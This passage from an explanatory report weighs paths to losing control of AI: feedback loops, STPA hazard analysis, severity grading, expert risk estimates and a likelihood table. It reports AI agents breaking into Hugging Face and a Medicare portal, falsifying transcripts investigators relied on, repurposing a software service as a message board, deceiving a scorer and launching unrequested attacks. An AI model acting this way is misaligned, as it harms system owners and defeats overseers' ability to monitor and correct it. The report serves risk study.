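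The Dutch scandal involved a similar cycle that didn't depend on AI. The tax office chose the strict repayment rule and defended it in court. When the highest administrative court let the rule stand, the office took this as proof that it was right and applied the rule more widely. An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that administrators and judges had reinforced each other for years.

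A self-learning model can reinforce its own bias in the same way. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain mistakes. If officials check half of the first group's applications and a tenth of the second's, they will find mistakes in about 50 from the first and 10 from the second. A model that treats every unchecked application as correct will learn that the first group is five times as risky, and officials will then check that group even more often. Developers can avoid this by comparing only applications that officials checked and by including some chosen at random. The inquiry's remit didn't cover whether the Dutch model went wrong in this way.

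The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for the first steps of a vicious cycle involving AI agents. The agents falsified entries in some of the transcripts that investigators later had to use, and the investigators relied on one of the models involved to read them. But the attack then led to stronger oversight, as it brought in outside evaluators, a lawsuit and more monitoring. Conspicuous failures give people a reason to strengthen oversight, so the cycles that go furthest will probably begin with changes that attract little attention, such as a company not replacing the staff who used to ask awkward questions.

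AI can also support cycles in which improvements reinforce each other. It could help investigators trace which system took an action, or help a small regulator keep up with a fast-moving industry. A regulator that found more problems this way could make a better case for the access it needs to find others.

### Looking for dangerous paths in advance

Barrett and colleagues look for such paths using a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA looks for ways a whole system could leave its safe limits, while older methods mostly look for parts that might break. Someone could have applied STPA's four steps to the Dutch tax office roughly as follows.

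| Step | What it might have found |
|---|---|
| Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them | A family falls into debt because the office demands money it doesn't really owe |
| Draw who controls whom, and what information comes back | Ministers direct the office and the office pays parents, while objections, court rulings and complaints carry information back |
| List the actions that could be unsafe | Stopping payments before investigating, or continuing to collect a debt after discovering an error |
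| Work out how each could happen | The same officials judge their own decisions, and ministers treat each complaint as an isolated case |

In the third step, analysts ask of each action what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon or went on too long. These questions would have drawn their attention to the objections procedure, even if the model, the officials and the courts were all following their instructions. The drawing also helps when categories overlap, because analysts can follow one path through several kinds of failure without having to classify it as any one of them.

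These paths are easier to find in hindsight. The result also depends heavily on which losses analysts list in the first step. If the tax office had listed only payments to fraudsters as a loss, the same method could have led it to recommend even more checks on parents.

STPA identifies how a loss could happen but not how likely it is, so it can't supply the percentages for the chain calculation. The version that Barrett and colleagues developed for AI covers a simple system in operation, and they say it doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself, or people and AI who share control. Even the Dutch office is partly a case of shared control, because a model selected applications and officials decided them.

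The method also doesn't try to solve alignment, and its authors regard its use for much more capable AI as an open question. An agent looking for a way around its limits may use a connection that nobody drew. For example, OpenAI's agents turned a service that supplied them with software into a message board. An analyst who had drawn that service only as a source of software would have missed that path.

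## Which failures are most plausible in the near and medium term?

A way of losing control can be possible without being likely, and its likelihood depends on the period. In the near term, up to the end of 2028, organisations will mostly use today's AI systems or their close successors, so current evidence is a reasonable guide. In the medium term, from 2029 to about 2036, AI may be able to do things that nobody has yet tested, so forecasts have to rely more on theory.

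Five questions help to compare the failures:

- Has it already happened?
- What would AI have to be able to do that it can't do now?
- How many people would it reach?
- How fast would it spread?
- Could people reverse it?

Past cases and missing capabilities mostly help in judging how likely a failure is, while reach and reversibility help in judging how bad it would be. Speed matters for both, because a fast failure does more harm before anyone reacts and leaves less time to stop a small problem from growing. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers distinguish decisive loss of control, a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until some event triggers a collapse. People have more time to respond to accumulative loss but fewer obvious reasons to do so.

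Likelihood and severity need separate ratings. Suppose one failure has a 90% chance and would cost $1 billion, while another has a 1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The first is far more plausible, but its expected cost is $0.9 billion, against $10 billion for the second. This ranking depends on the second failure's probability, which nobody can measure well. If it were actually 0.05%, the expected cost would fall to $0.5 billion, less than the first's.

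### Grading losses by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Deviations are fairly easy to contain, bounded losses are very damaging and hard to stop, and strict losses of control, the highest grade, are permanent and affect all of humanity, as extinction would.

To see which grades other researchers had in mind, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

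score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The dollar figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation.

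Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses, including engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The other four were strict losses, and all ended in human extinction. None was a deviation, although every real incident Stix and colleagues discuss would be one.

They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario has the same score on both, and their graph can't distinguish a large, brief loss from a smaller one that lasts. The flash crash of 2010 hit a whole market but was soon over, whereas the Dutch benefits scandal hit a small part of the population for years. The method also assesses each event separately. If 10,000 companies each lost $1 million because their staff could no longer work without AI, the total would be $10 billion, but no single loss would come near the threshold.

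Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment, which they considered too uncertain, and didn't estimate likelihoods. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded losses, but that reflects what researchers write about and isn't evidence that bounded losses are twice as likely as extinction.

### What experts estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single probability for loss of control, because experts disagree too much. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. To cause it, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

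The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time weren't capable enough to cause people to lose control. Agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent the machines.

Part of that judgement is now out of date. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days to break into Hugging Face, and they found ways around many obstacles. But Hugging Face then locked them out, so the attack is much better evidence that agents can sustain a long operation than that they can survive people's attempts to stop them.

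In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered this question. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Leaving out the lowest and highest 5%, answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

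These numbers are hard to use for ranking failures. The question gave no date, so the 5% isn't an estimate for 2028 or 2036. It also combined extinction with disempowerment and didn't specify a cause, so a researcher who feared rogue agents and one who feared a slow loss of influence could give the same answer.

Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people about to hear a talk on the subject at Harvard. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such a talk. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or the like, so the models were probably repeating what people had written,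 and their answers aren't a second expert opinion.

A more useful study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts answered over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's anonymous answers between rounds. For each risk, they gave one estimate assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that those bodies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

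| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, so the experts' estimates aren't estimates of the chance of mass death. The risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe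 would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results that way.

The estimates are probably too high. Some of the experts had put themselves forward, and each rated only risks in their own field, where people tend to be most worried. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. But those forecasts covered only events that caused about 800 million deaths, so the estimates differ partly because the tournaments asked a different question, as well as asking different people.

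The study may also understate slow failures. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named the risks that worried them most, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find it easier to imagine an attack reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so.

### What incident counts can show

A rise in reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become less safe. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023. But the database relies largely on news reports. If journalists had covered 2% of incidents in one year and 3% in the next, the count would have risen by half with no change in the number of incidents. More people also used AI in 2024, so the count could have risen even if each use had become safer.

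Companies' records can supply the missing total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people. The figure shows that few of the relevant cases are likely to reach a public database, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises.

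Incident databases over-represent failures that are sudden and visible, with an identifiable victim. Nobody files a report when a firm stops training beginners, or when an editor accepts a chatbot's summary without checking it. The databases also miss what companies haven't disclosed. No public count could have included the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal for almost three months, because it hadn't been disclosed. If governments make reporting compulsory, counts will probably jump even if AI becomes safer. Counts are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but a poor way to compare break-ins by AI agents with deskilling.

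### The case for misaligned agents

Researchers who see misaligned agents as the main danger can point to what agents have already done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for in almost a third of simulated runs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), cited by Chin and colleagues, propose seven warning signs of loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. The July agents showed at least two of these when they took over computing infrastructure and tried to deceive a scorer they believed was checking them.

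Stix and colleagues argue that more serious cases will follow. As AI improves, companies and governments will have stronger economic and strategic reasons to use it in power grids, armies and AI research. Eventually, some systems will have enough ability and access to cause a disaster if they are misaligned or simply malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever.

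This argument has no timeline, but some people inside AI companies expect the danger soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He knows more about unreleased models than most outsiders do, but this is one person's judgement, and people who spend their careers on a danger may overestimate it.

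Much depends on whether agents will acquire lasting aims of their own. The evidence from July mostly fits agents fixated on a task, which would probably stop once they finished it. That is a good reason to doubt that extinction is close, but a weaker reason to doubt a bounded loss of control, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task could still do billions of dollars of damage if it controlled a payment network.

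### The case for slow erosion

Others expect people to lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, without any AI system deceiving anyone or escaping.

One argument for this view is that several things must go wrong together for an agent to cause a disaster. If a given system had a 30% chance of meeting each of the Safety Report's three conditions, independently, its chance of meeting all three would be only 2.7%. But many organisations use AI, and only one system has to cause a disaster. If 1,000 systems each had a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63%. So the argument is stronger for any particular system than for the world as a whole.

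The best evidence for slow erosion of human control comes from particular workplaces, trials and occupations. At the software company whose engineers doubled their output with AI, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. In trials that gave people an AI assistant and then took it away, they did somewhat worse afterward than people who had never had one. Employment has fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though AI may not be the main cause.

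Evidence of a wider loss is much weaker. Governments' revenue from labour taxes is at a record high, and officials still make most important decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "highly speculative" that many individual losses could add up to society-wide effects, and notes that researchers have no good way to measure such effects.

Chin and colleagues cite Bales's (2024) distinction between incapacitation and disenfranchisement. AI incapacitates people when it undermines their power to get what they want, and disenfranchises them when AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A hospital whose doctors can't work without AI has lost some capacity, but its patients can still vote. Incapacitation is already happening in places, while disenfranchisement would require AI to replace far more human work than it does now.

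### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, and expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. Similarly, a hospital that buys a better AI model still has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. These delays give people time to learn from early failures.

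Recent events give this view some support. Several American banks restricted their agents after the attack on Hugging Face, Klarna hired people again when its service got worse, and OpenAI shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Adoption is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that under 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

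The same report finds that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Institutions may still adopt it slowly, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot but rebuilding a hospital's procedures takes years. That slowness is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because chatbots can spread errors and flattery long before institutions change.

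Slow adoption also does little to protect people from agents inside AI companies, since Hugging Face hadn't put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to doubt a rapid loss of jobs and political influence than to doubt the danger from escaped agents.

### How much depends on the pace of progress?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a wide range of paths for AI progress to 2030 plausible. Shortages of data or energy could slow or stop progress. At the other extreme, AI could speed up AI research, which could accelerate progress dramatically. The length of tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

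A rough projection shows how far apart these paths could be by the end of 2028. It starts from the 11.3-hour time horizon that METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. That figure isn't robust, so the results are only illustrative.

| The horizon doubles every | Horizon at the end of 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 2,000 hours | A year |
| 7 months | About 220 hours | Five or six weeks |
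| 14 months | About 50 hours | Just over a week |

One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues forecast that leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. This forecast is fairly slow, since models would reach 80 hours in early 2028 on the seven-month trend. The expert still saw it as a reason to worry, because such models could carry out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

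If progress is fast, misaligned agents rank higher. An agent that can work for months gives its supervisors more to check, and companies will want to give it more access. Slow erosion would also speed up, because AI could replace more workers before governments changed their taxes or schools changed what they teach. If progress is slow, agents' failures are more likely to stay small, and institutions have more time to adapt. Slow progress would do much less to prevent bad information, overreliance and lost skills, since today's AI is already good enough to cause them.

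A limited horizon can also restrict useful work more than it restricts attacks. In the simplified formula for METR's horizon, with *k* equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 220 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. A hospital that needs that reliability would have to wait for a better model before using it on longer tasks. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need it. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. AI may therefore become capable of serious harm well before it is dependable enough to run a hospital, so slow adoption may not keep people safe.

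### Ranking the failures

No study has rated all these failures on one scale. The likelihoods in the table are the author's inferences from the evidence, except "already happening", which records an observation. Each rating is the chance that the failure happens somewhere in the world during the period, and doesn't reflect how bad it would be. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" 50–90%, "possible" 20–50%, "unlikely" 5–20% and "very unlikely" below 5%. The ratings assume that AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace.

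| Failure | Up to the end of 2028 | 2029 to about 2036 | Strength of evidence | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people rely on false or biased information from AI | Already happening | Very likely | Strong for errors, weaker for their effect on decisions | Chatbots make few errors in independent tests and admit when they don't know |
| People follow wrong AI advice that they could have corrected | Already happening | Very likely | Strong in experiments, moderate at work | Workplace trials in which people catch most of the AI's mistakes |
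| An agent breaks into outside systems, but people contain it | Already happening | Very likely | Strong | Several years of close outside monitoring without a serious case |
| A developer overlooks a serious incident for weeks | Already happening | Likely | Strong, but from few cases | Developers quickly find test incidents that outsiders have planted |
| AI creates more work than people can properly check | Already happening | Likely | Moderate | The share of work that people or reliable tools check starts to rise |
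| An essential service can't cope when its AI fails | Possible | Likely | Moderate for lost practice, weak for whole services | Hospitals and other services pass regular drills without AI |
| An agent causes a bounded loss of control | Unlikely | Possible | Weak | An agent keeps its access to a critical system after people try to remove it |
| A small group uses AI to seize a country | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Weak, mostly theory | An army or police force replaces much of its staff with AI that answers to a few leaders |
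| Most people in a country lose their influence over its institutions | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Weak, mostly theory | Revenue from labour falls sharply and governments start to ignore lost votes or strikes |
| Human extinction or a similarly permanent loss | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, but experts disagree widely | Very weak, mostly theory and opinion | Agents outside the laboratory copy themselves, hide and resist removal |

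The near-term rating for a bounded loss is the least certain. The threshold for a bounded loss is $1.4 billion, far below the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used, and their experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. If that estimate is right, a bounded loss would be even more likely. However, the experts probably overestimated the risk, people have contained every agent incident so far, and a bounded loss has to be hard to stop as well as expensive. Fast progress, or a rush to put agents in charge of payments and power grids, would raise the rating to "possible".

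The two periods also overlap more than the table suggests, because some failures begin years before anyone notices them. If in 2027 a hospital stops training doctors to work without AI, its records may look fine until the mid-2030s, when the doctors who learned without AI begin to retire.
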